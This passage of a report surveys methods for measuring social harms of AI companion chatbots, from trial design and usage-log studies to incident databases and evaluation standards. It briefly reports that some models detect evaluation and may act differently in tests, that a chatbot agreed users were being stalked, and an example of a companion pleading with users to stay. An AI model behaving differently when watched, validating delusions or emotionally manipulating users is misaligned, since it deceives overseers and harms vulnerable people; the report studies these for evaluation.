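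Vaccaro and colleagues, who write about AI that helps people do harm, instead consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they keep the threshold at 0.05 and ask for at least 95% power. The resulting trial needs 650 people per group instead of 666, and it would miss a real effect one time in 20 instead of one time in five. This design seems better for testing a suspected harm. The two positions differ less for trials that register their plans in advance and have more than 1,000 people per group, since the guidelines allow those trials a looser threshold. With 1,040 people per group and a threshold of 0.05, researchers would have 95% power even if a fifth of the controls cheated.

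The guidelines may be too optimistic about effect sizes. They recommend that researchers with no earlier results plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which requires only 167 to 296 people per group at the stricter threshold. Even with 296 people per group, a trial would detect an effect of 0.2 only about 35% of the time. The differences between versions of ChatGPT in the four-week trial were small, so researchers should probably plan for a small effect in a companion trial.

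Testing whether a chatbot affects vulnerable users differently from others requires even more people, roughly four times the sample for the main effect according to the guidelines, or about 2,660 people per group in the example. Few existing studies are nearly this large. Of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three had more than 1,000 participants in total. A trial of the median size, with 55 people in each of two groups, would have 80% power only for effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, even at the looser threshold.

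Some researchers reject this kind of calculation altogether. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tested its protocol with volunteers, concludes that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies. It favors detailed descriptions of how AI changes what people do, and argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions would help explain how a companion draws people in, so Guideline 17 recommends interviews and chat logs. But a regulator considering whether to restrict daily reminders needs to know whether they increase dependence and by how much, and a few case histories can't settle that.

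### Protecting the participants

An experiment that tests for a suspected harm may cause that harm. The guidelines therefore require approval from an ethics board and informed consent. Participants must know that an AI is involved, that the researchers record their conversations, and what happens to their data. They must actively agree, with no boxes ticked in advance, and should be able to accept some uses of their data and refuse others. Researchers use short questions to check that participants have understood. If researchers need to deceive participants, the ethics board must approve the deception, and the researchers must tell participants the truth afterwards.

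Researchers also decide in advance which harms to look for, such as over-reliance, loss of skills or psychological effects, and measure them in the same way in both groups. They report every harm, including those too rare to be statistically significant. If nine people with the full companion and two with the plainer version stopped seeing their friends, the report would include both figures. A higher dropout rate in one group is another warning sign.

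The guidelines are weaker on how to help participants who get into trouble during the trial. Guideline 32 recommends stopping rules, but it mainly tracks data quality problems, such as duplicate accounts and suspiciously fast answers. Guideline 31 suggests replying to participants within 24 to 48 hours, which is far too slow for a person in crisis. A companion trial would need a clinician on call and a rule for pausing if serious distress became more common in one group. Medical trials often leave the decision to pause to an independent committee that can see the results as they come in and has no stake in finishing the study.

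The guidelines suggest offering the AI to the control group after the study, to be fair to them. That makes sense for a tutoring program but would be unwise for a product that may cause dependence. Researchers also need to plan how the trial ends, since some users of the Soulmate app grieved when it shut down.

None of the 33 guidelines deals specifically with minors. Ethics boards generally expect a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. But parents may also want to read the conversations, and teenagers may hide the behaviour researchers want to study if they think their parents will see it. The consent form should therefore state who can read what, and when the researchers would have to break confidentiality.

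Excluding vulnerable adults makes a trial safer but provides no evidence about the people most at risk. Researchers can instead recruit people who already use an AI companion heavily and randomly assign some of them to a version with fewer reminders or a daily limit. This exposes nobody to more of the product than they had already chosen. Such a trial can show whether a change to the product reduces dependence, but not how dependence begins.

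Companies can avoid most of these protections. They routinely show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results, often with no consent beyond the terms of service. In the United States, the federal rules on research with human subjects mainly cover studies that the government funds or conducts. In 2012 Facebook altered the mix of positive and negative posts that about 689,000 users saw for a week, to test whether this affected the emotions those users expressed in their own posts. Academics helped write up the study, but Cornell University's ethics board decided it didn't need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

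The maker of a companion chatbot could likewise test whether a sadder goodbye message keeps users talking longer. This would be a trial of emotional manipulation on lonely people, and nobody outside the company might ever hear of it. The guidelines apply only to researchers who choose to follow them. A law or an industry rule could require independent review of any company experiment that might plausibly affect users' mental health, while exempting tests of features such as the colour of a button.

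### How the guidelines compare with earlier checklists

Medicine has had checklists for AI trials since 2020. SPIRIT-AI covers the plan researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the report they publish afterwards. STREAM, from 2025, covers the reports AI companies publish about their models.

| Checklist | What it covers | Size | Main gap for a companion trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | Plans for clinical trials of AI | 15 items added to a general checklist | Written for health care |
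| CONSORT-AI | Reports of finished clinical trials of AI | 14 items added to a general checklist | Leaves out AI that keeps learning during use |
| STREAM | Reports of benchmark tests for chemical and biological dangers | 28 criteria | Only provisional advice on studies with people |
| The 33 guidelines | Design, analysis and reporting of trials of AI's effects on people | 33 guidelines | Little on participants' safety during the trial |

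A survey of 103 people helped shape SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, according to *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Thirty-one of them then met for two days to vote on each item, which needed 80% of the vote to be included (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). Researchers who follow CONSORT-AI state which version of the AI they used and whether it changed during the trial. They also report any analysis of its errors or explain why they did none.

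STREAM differs in that it is also a marking scheme. A company's report earns a point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria, and McCaslin and colleagues consider it insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets all of them. One criterion is whether the report states in advance which results would show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability. The marks reflect how well a company describes its tests, so a bad test could still score highly if it is described thoroughly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to recent reports.

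Researchers don't always follow a reporting checklist. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked 74 reports of medical trials against the CONSORT-AI checklist. Only nine cited the checklist, and only 17 (23%) gave full details of the model's version. The count of 17 excludes any report that named the version but didn't say whether it had changed. None of the reports fully explained how the researchers dealt with poor-quality input. That item was already contentious at the meeting that Liu and colleagues describe, where it won only 77% of the vote at first and passed after rewording.

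One problem is that CONSORT-AI suits older kinds of AI. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* gives the example of a system that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays, for which researchers can specify how sharp an image has to be. There is no equivalent standard for the messages a lonely person types to a companion chatbot. The checklist also has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. Ko and colleagues consider this prompt essential for repeating a trial. In a companion chatbot, it may include an instruction to act like a loving partner, so the prompt could matter more than the version number.

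### Whether the rules are worth following

Following all 33 guidelines takes a lot of work. A small university team would have to register a plan, validate its questionnaire, track what participants use, recruit hundreds of people and publish its data. The guidelines' developers argue against a shorter version for small teams because the rules depend on one another. For example, a registered plan offers little protection if researchers don't then disclose all their outcomes. The developers would rather make the full set easier to follow by providing ready-made templates, sample-size calculators and training.

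This reply is only partly convincing. Some of the rules only work together, but others, such as naming the primary outcome in advance or completing the template sentence, are useful alone and take almost no effort. Recruitment is the main expense, and no template reduces it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that academics work with companies that release a product in stages. The people who have to wait can then serve as a comparison group at little extra cost, provided that the order of release is unrelated to who they are.

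Rapid change is a harder problem. Paskov and colleagues note that the research question, as well as the model, may change during a long study. The guidelines' team concedes that tracking versions doesn't solve this. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, supplemented by forecasts when the question changes faster than researchers can study it. Rapid change may be less of a problem for studies of dependence than for studies of skills. A new model can make last year's trial of coding or biology obsolete. But if people become attached to a chatbot because it remembers them and sends messages every evening, a trial of those features could stay relevant through several generations of models, though nobody has yet shown that it would.

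The guidelines are also untested. The small group that wrote them acknowledges that nobody has checked whether following them produces better studies, and it wants expert review and pilot tests before anyone relies on them to design trials or make policy. The group wrote them in a mentoring programme for AI safety research, using a language model to suggest candidates that it then selected and revised. There has been no vote like the one on CONSORT-AI. The group points out that medicine, psychology and economics have used the component practices for decades, and it cites evidence that journals that require data sharing publish more reproducible results.

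That evidence supports some of the parts, but not the whole set or the adaptations to AI. Even the trials in Ko and colleagues' review that cited CONSORT-AI had major technical gaps, which is another reason for caution. A funder could test the guidelines by giving them to a random half of the teams whose trials it supports, then having reviewers rate the results without knowing which teams received them.

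## Measuring effects after release

Trials can miss harms that are rare, slow to develop or thinly spread across a population. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants has only about an 18% chance of including at least one affected person. At the same rate, a product with 20 million users would harm 2,000 people.

A system may also behave differently once it is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in tests. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary but few validated methods for it. How people interact with AI came up more in the workshops than in the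 papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected it.

### Field testing and NIST's ARIA programme

In a field test, researchers recruit people, let them use a system in a realistic setting, record the conversations and ask about the experience. NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combines field tests with two other kinds of test. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, describe three levels:

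- Model testing: evaluators send scripted prompts to confirm that the application does what its developer claims.
- Red teaming: people try to break the application's safeguards.
- Field testing: people use the application for an ordinary task, then answer questions about what they saw and what they intend to do next.

Trained assessors label the conversations from all three levels.

The pilot used harmless tasks as stand-ins for risky ones. A chatbot that had to discuss a television series without revealing later episodes stood in for one that must withhold information about dangerous biological materials. A meal planner represented the risk that a system works less well for some groups, and a travel planner represented the risk of confident false statements.

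*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil et al., 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to NIST's pilot. NIST's aim for field testing, as quoted by the consultancy ML Strategies, was hundreds or even thousands of participants over several sessions, with control conditions. The pilot was always going to be smaller, and *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall et al., 2025) reports feedback from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

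NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications on a scale from 0 to 10. A higher score means a greater risk that the application does its job badly or unreliably.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall (highest of the three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television chatbot | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

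These scores can't rank the applications, because each one did a different task and NIST hasn't yet calculated margins of error. They are more useful for comparing levels of testing within one application. The meal planner, for example, did worst on scripted prompts and best with field testers. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that the assessors caught, the application may handle isolated prompts badly, or the scripts may not resemble real requests (one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better").

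Scoring details also matter at this scale. Field testers' answers about the television chatbot produced a score of 5.00, the highest from users in the pilot. But this corresponds to the midpoint of a seven-point questionnaire, so the typical tester was lukewarm rather than harmed. In 111 of 741 uncalibrated judgements, assessors couldn't tell whether an application had broken one of its rules.

The main weakness of a field test like this is that the use is still artificial, because people do an assigned task and predict their own behaviour instead of living with the consequences. The pilot would have been particularly unsuitable for testing a companion chatbot, because its rules required each application to reset after every session. The chatbot couldn't have remembered its users between sessions, and memory may be part of why people become attached to it.

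ARIA does not certify products (GovCIO Media & Research, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation. A separate NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. NIST seems to be putting more effort into helping others run such tests, and it appears to have published ARIA results only from the pilot.

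### Usage logs

Companies that run chatbots already have records of real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. To protect privacy, language models did most of the reading:

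1. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model rated the rest on scales with four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe.
3. The larger model described the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone word for word.

In 0.076% of conversations, Claude had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by agreeing that relatives or government agencies were stalking them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software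 development. Because software made up about 40% of all use, an overall average would greatly understate the problem in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

These figures describe what could happen to the user. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user's view of reality had actually become distorted. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

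The rates depend on how accurately the model classifies conversations, and even a small error rate matters when the harm is rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 50 of the 76 it flagged in every 100,000 would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first screen also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

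The privacy rules limited the team to single conversations, so it couldn't follow a person who gradually came to depend on the chatbot. In a separate set of conversations that users had sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The team couldn't determine why. Anthropic released new models that month, but the mix of people who sent feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that tracked only satisfaction could mistake a growing harm for a success.

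### Data donated by users

Researchers outside the company can ask users for their chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under European data protection law to get their histories from OpenAI, then uploaded them to the researchers' website and filled in a survey. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat (a large collection of chatbot conversations) and 2.6 among 300 of its heaviest users. Donated histories let researchers follow the same person for months and compare the conversations with survey answers, which Sharma and colleagues couldn't do.

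People who donate their data differ from those who don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) matched ChatGPT histories to records of paid work on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. It found that few submissions involved AI, that a small number of people made most of those, and that researchers routinely approved them. Of the 2,884 people in the original study, 767 donated a ChatGPT history, and the follow-up analysed histories from 425 (15% of the original group). Someone who regularly used ChatGPT to cheat on surveys would have had good reason to drop out. Because the behaviour is concentrated in a small number of people, losing a few of them could change the result a lot.

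For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI donated their conversations through a browser extension. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more to them, and people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person is to donate and then uses that estimate to adjust the main results. The correction works best with a measured variable that affects whether people donate but not the outcome being studied. Such a variable is hard to find when the outcome is well-being, since loneliness, for example, could easily affect both donation and well-being.

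### Incident reports

An entry in an incident database starts when someone notices and reports a harm or near miss. Editors decide whether the event qualifies and classify it, and analysts then look for patterns. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices that designers of such a system must make, including what policy goal it serves and who submits reports.

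Existing AI incident databases use different criteria, which makes them difficult to combine. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers a shared form with 29 criteria, so that countries can describe incidents in the same way but still decide for themselves how to respond. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, began with 88 possible criteria from its AI classification system, its AI incident monitor, the separate AI Incident Database, and its product recall portal. It then narrowed them down by relevance, frequency, and feedback from policymakers and experts.

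A better form only helps if someone fills it in. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Journalists may report a death that followed months of conversation with a chatbot, but they are unlikely to hear about a man who gradually stopped seeing his friends. Even reported incidents may not be escalated. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding which incidents need urgent attention. They tested these on ten cases, some involving psychological harm, and concluded that common features of such criteria lead to systematic under-detection.

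Incident counts are also misleading without a count of users. Here are some invented figures for a companion chatbot:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious dependence | 40 | 90 |
| Users | 2 million | 9 million |
| Reports per million users | 20 | 10 |
| Share of cases that anyone reports | 5% | 10% |
| Actual cases per million users | 400 | 100 |

The number of reports more than doubles, but the number per million users halves. If publicity has also made people twice as likely to report a case, the actual rate of cases has fallen by three quarters. Anyone who saw only the first row would conclude that the product had become more dangerous. Hours of use would be a better basis for comparison than the number of users, but outsiders often can't get either figure from the company.

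### Staged release

Companies often launch a feature in some places before others. Researchers can treat the delay as a natural experiment, meaning one in which they don't choose who gets the feature first. They measure the outcome in both the early and late places before the first launch, and again just before the late places get the feature. They then subtract the change in the late places from the change in the early ones, a method called difference-in-differences.

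Suppose a companion chatbot gets long-term memory in some cities in March and in the rest in September. Between February and August, the average dependence score rises by 0.30 points in the early cities and 0.22 in the later ones.

estimated effect = 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08

An evaluator who compared only the early cities before and after the change would have attributed the whole 0.30 rise to the new memory. Results from the later cities suggest that most of the rise would have happened anyway, perhaps because people were getting used to the product.

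The estimate of 0.08 is correct only if scores in the two groups of cities would otherwise have risen by the same amount. That may not be true if the company launched first where use was growing fastest. If scores in the early cities would have risen by 0.27 anyway, the feature's real effect is only 0.03. After the launch, a rival might offer the same feature in the later cities, raising scores there and hiding part of the effect. Or the new memory might attract lonelier customers, so that the average rises even though no existing user has become more dependent. Researchers can avoid this last problem by following the same people throughout.

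They can also check whether scores in the two groups moved together in the months before the launch. If so, the assumption is more plausible, though still unproven. A company could do better by randomising the order in which cities get the feature, which would turn the release into a randomised trial. The trial would need a fair number of cities, because with only two, the effect of a local advertising campaign could be mistaken for an effect of the feature.

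Economists have used similar comparisons to study the effects of AI on work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records. It estimated the effect of chatbots on earnings and hours by comparing workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. It found no significant effect on either, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. By contrast, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations.

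Both could be right, since AI might leave the pay of existing staff unchanged while firms hire fewer beginners. But the American result assumes that employment in the two sets of occupations would otherwise have followed the same path. That may not hold, because technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The study adjusts for shocks to individual firms, which removes some of this problem but perhaps not all. Both studies use data from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the far more capable systems of late 2026.

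### How far the comparison with drug safety goes

Drug regulators don't expect trials to find every side effect. Weidinger and colleagues point out that some problems can emerge only after doctors start prescribing a drug for new purposes or to people whom the trials left out. Reports to an American vaccine database helped reveal that some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. Another database showed that some medical devices worked less well for patients of some races, and the findings informed guidance on who should take part in trials.

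AI evaluators could use reports in the same way. A few similar complaints can't establish how common a harm is, but they can help researchers decide what to study next. If several users reported that an AI companion had begged them not to log off, its developer could search the logs for similar conversations and add the situation to its tests before the next release.

The products that regulators monitor are less comparable. A drug has an approved purpose and a recommended dose, whereas developers deliberately make generative AI open-ended. Weidinger and colleagues add that the same input can produce different outputs, and that a person's relationship with a chatbot can develop in unexpected ways.

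Emotional dependence on a chatbot is also harder to measure in practice than a vaccine side effect such as myocarditis. Health authorities know roughly how many doses people have received, doctors can test for myocarditis, and researchers can compare its frequency with that in unvaccinated people. For emotional dependence, the company holds the usage figures, experts disagree about the definition, and there is no natural rate among people who don't use chatbots to compare against. A dependent user may also not see anyone about it, whereas a patient with chest pain will probably see a doctor, who can file a report.

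A vaccine also stays the same after it leaves the factory, while a company can change a chatbot overnight. Most users can't say which version of the chatbot they used, so the company would have to add the version to their reports.

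## Reporting templates and formal standards

A user's complaint is hard to act on if nobody knows which version of the chatbot it concerns, and a benchmark score is hard to interpret without the settings that produced it. A shared template could include fields for the version and the settings. People often call such a template a standard, but they also use the word for documents with very different purposes. The requirements below are invented.

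| Type of standard | What it fixes | What the maker of a companion chatbot would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Process rule | How an organisation works | Put someone in charge of the risk of dependence, assess it before each release, and keep records |
| Test method | How to take a measurement | Run 400 scripted conversations and have three trained raters label each one |
| Reporting format | What to publish with a result | State the version, the settings, the raters' instructions and the margin of error |
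| Pass mark | Which results are good enough | Make sure the chatbot pleads with users to stay in no more than 2% of conversations |

A company that had assessed the risk and kept its records could meet the process rule even if its chatbot pleaded in half of its conversations. The test method would reveal the pleading, and the reporting format would let outsiders interpret the result, but only the pass mark would require the company to change the product. A pass mark is also meaningless without a test method, because a 2% limit could be strict or lenient depending on what the simulated users say.

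A formal standard, meaning one agreed in a recognised standards body, can be any of these types. Most existing formal standards for AI are process rules or test methods.

### International standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, Portail Qualité.

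ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a process standard for organisations that develop or use AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation follows it. Under it, the maker of the companion would have to consider the consequences for users and society, but would decide for itself how much dependence to accept. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying out and documenting this kind of impact assessment. It deals directly with effects on people but doesn't supply a test for dependence.

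The ISO/IEC 42119 series is about testing. Part 2 covers testing techniques, and part 3 covers ways to verify that a system meets its requirements. MLCommons reports that both parts have reached the publication stage and that both cite its benchmarks as examples. Because the benchmarks are examples rather than requirements, a company could follow either part without running AILuminate.

Part 8 is the most relevant to chatbots. It covers the quality, including the safety, of systems that turn a text prompt into a text reply. MLCommons is helping to write it and says its central question is what makes a benchmark useful. The project began in September 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO still lists it as an early-stage working group draft. It builds on ISO/IEC 23282, a standard for evaluating language systems that was also unfinished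 in July 2026. Part 8 does not appear to cover AI companions that talk aloud.

ISO/IEC TR 42106, published on 20 July 2026, is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. According to IEC (2026), its aim is to examine whether benchmarking could vary with a system's complexity and context of use. That approach could eventually justify stricter tests for an AI companion than for an office assistant, but so far the committee has only studied whether it is feasible.

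Portail Qualité lists four drafts that are more closely related to social harms. Their topics are AI-enhanced nudging (steering people's choices without forbidding any of them), societal and ethical concerns, the risks of generative AI, and the data an incident report should contain. The nudging draft could apply to a chatbot's daily reminders. The drafts on societal concerns and generative AI are described as guidance, so they are unlikely to impose duties.

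### Guidance and test programmes from governments

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on benchmarks that software runs and scores automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three stages: define the objective and select benchmarks, run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results. The advice is voluntary. The comment period closed in March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

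Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on such methods through a body that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its name is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on NIST's draft and is meant for third-party evaluators. It recommends that they define what they are measuring, inspect the test questions by hand where possible, and check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

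This is good advice for anyone who uses an AI judge to assess a companion, but the guidance doesn't cover most of what an evaluator would want to know about dependence. It leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as a count of how often the chatbot pleads with users. It also leaves out red teaming, the interpretation of results, and studies of what AI helps people do. NIST has since begun to address the last of these with a draft on evaluating "uplift", which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies involve people, but they look for a gain in ability rather than dependence.

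NIST also launched a testbed called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data the developers have never seen and publishes the results. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) lists the first three tasks, which involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None concerns a social harm, but the design could still be useful for evaluating one because outsiders can offer data as well as models. For example, clinicians could propose a hidden set of conversations with lonely users, if NIST were willing to add the task.

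Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a research centre under China's industry ministry was recruiting companies and experts for an AI safety benchmark in July 2026. The plan covers six qualities (content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness) and 31 risks in five categories. Fairness and privacy are social concerns, but emotional dependence isn't among the six qualities. The centre wants the benchmark to support "industrial compliance", so it could become the basis for a pass mark.

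### European standards and the code of practice

In the EU, a formal standard can carry legal weight. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards in support of a law. The Commission then checks each standard against the law and can list it in the EU's Official Journal, as its *General FAQ* explains. Authorities presume that a company following a listed standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity".

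The first standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It took effect as a listed standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It sets process requirements for providers of high-risk AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. An ordinary companion chatbot probably isn't in that category, so its maker could ignore the standard. Companies that are covered can't simply rely on ISO/IEC 42001, because existing standards don't match the Act's list of obligations, according to *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body.

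Other European standards are still in draft, including ones on risk management, human oversight and bias, and a report on assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights is planned. The draft on bias is the most promising for evaluating social harms because it is supposed to include measures as well as requirements.

Developers of AI models can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act, though the code is not a formal standard. It treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and one appendix requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These demanding requirements apply only to developers of the most capable models, so a small firm that builds an AI companion on someone else's model would usually not have to meet them.

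| Document | Type | Status | Does it touch social harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process rule | Published 2023 | Yes, but the organisation sets its own limits |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on process | Published 2025 | Yes, through impact assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3 | Test methods | At the publication stage | Only through the benchmarks they cite |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Test method | Early draft | Possibly, as part of safety |
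| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Background report | Published July 2026 | Not directly |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Guidance on test methods and reporting | Draft, January 2026 | Little, since it focuses on capabilities |
| NIST AITE | Test programme | Running since July 2026 | No |
| EN 18286 | Process rule | In force October 2026 | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| EU code of practice | Process rule with conditions for tests | In use | Yes, mainly manipulation |
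| China's benchmark | Test method | In development, July 2026 | Yes, including fairness and privacy |

None of these documents appears to set an acceptable level of emotional dependence or a method for measuring it. The process rules cover social harms because they can require a company to consider a harm without specifying how to measure it.

### Reporting formats

The best-known reporting format is the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card does the same for a whole product, including its safeguards. Reuel and colleagues note that both are now fairly standard, but that developers differ in which evaluations they report. Cards are also mostly prose, so comparing 50 models means reading 50 documents and copying out the numbers.

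The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, has designed a machine-readable format for evaluation results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format and a public database of results that use it. To show why the format is needed, the paper cites Meta's LLaMA 65B model, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general knowledge benchmark because of differences in the software that ran the test.

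The table shows a completed record for an invented test of the companion chatbot. The names in code style are the format's own.

| Field | Required? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | Yes | 0.2.2 |
| `evaluation_id` | Yes | farewell-test/acme/companion-4.2/1793491200 |
| `retrieved_timestamp` | Yes | 1793491200 (1 November 2026, when the team created the record) |
| `source_metadata` | Yes | Direct evaluation by a university team; third party |
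| `eval_library` | Yes | The team's own software, version 1.3 |
| `model_info` | Yes | acme/companion-4.2, reached through the company's servers |
| `evaluation_results`: `evaluation_name` | Yes | Farewell test |
| `evaluation_results`: `source_data` | Yes | Private set of 400 scripted conversations |
| `evaluation_results`: `metric_config` | Yes | Share of conversations in which the chatbot pleads with the user to stay; from 0 to 1; lower is better |
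| `evaluation_results`: `score_details` | Yes | 0.12 (48 of 400), with an optional 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.15 |
| `evaluation_results`: `generation_config` | No | Temperature 0.7; 12 turns; memory on; system prompt attached |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | No | 28 October 2026, when the team ran the test |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | No | Link to a file with all 400 conversations and their labels |

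Suppose the company runs the same test on the same version and reports 0.04. If both records contain only the required fields, a reader can see that the company tested its own product but can't tell why the scores differ. The optional settings might show that the company switched the memory off and stopped after five turns. The two results would then describe different conditions, and neither team need have made a mistake. (Temperature, the first setting in the record, controls how much a model's replies vary.)

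Batzner and colleagues kept the list of required fields short because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results, so a record can be valid without being comparable to others. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but the records were often incomplete. The service or company that ran the model was missing or unknown in 98% of results. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results included the temperature. For a test of social harms, it would make sense to require the settings, the system prompt, and the identity and instructions of any AI judge.

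The optional file of individual conversations helps readers find errors. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer with the published records. On one benchmark, the published answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, whereas the rerun produced text. In the farewell test, where a lower score is better, a blank reply would count as perfect behaviour, and the average would not reveal the error.

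The format supports multi-turn conversations, but it describes what a system does and has no dedicated place for what happens to its users. Batzner and colleagues say it only partly supports even people's preferences between models. A trial of the companion would also need to report who took part, for how long, and compared with what, as in the template sentence for experiments with people. Nobody has to use the format, but contributors can now have a score appear on the model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes this option.

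### Whether rules have to wait for common methods

Some people argue that regulators need common methods before their rules can have any effect. Others reply that early standards lock in poor measures and favour organisations that can afford to sit on committees. The premises of the two arguments can be checked separately.

Advocates of common methods argue that evaluators get different results without them, and the LLaMA scores support this. A pass mark needs an agreed method because, if a law had required a score of at least 60, the same model would have passed in one laboratory and failed in another.

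It is less clear that other rules do. Europe's rules seem to be a good example of rules waiting for standards. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission formally requested standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was adopted. The first one appeared more than three years later. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators cite late standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. That regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises.

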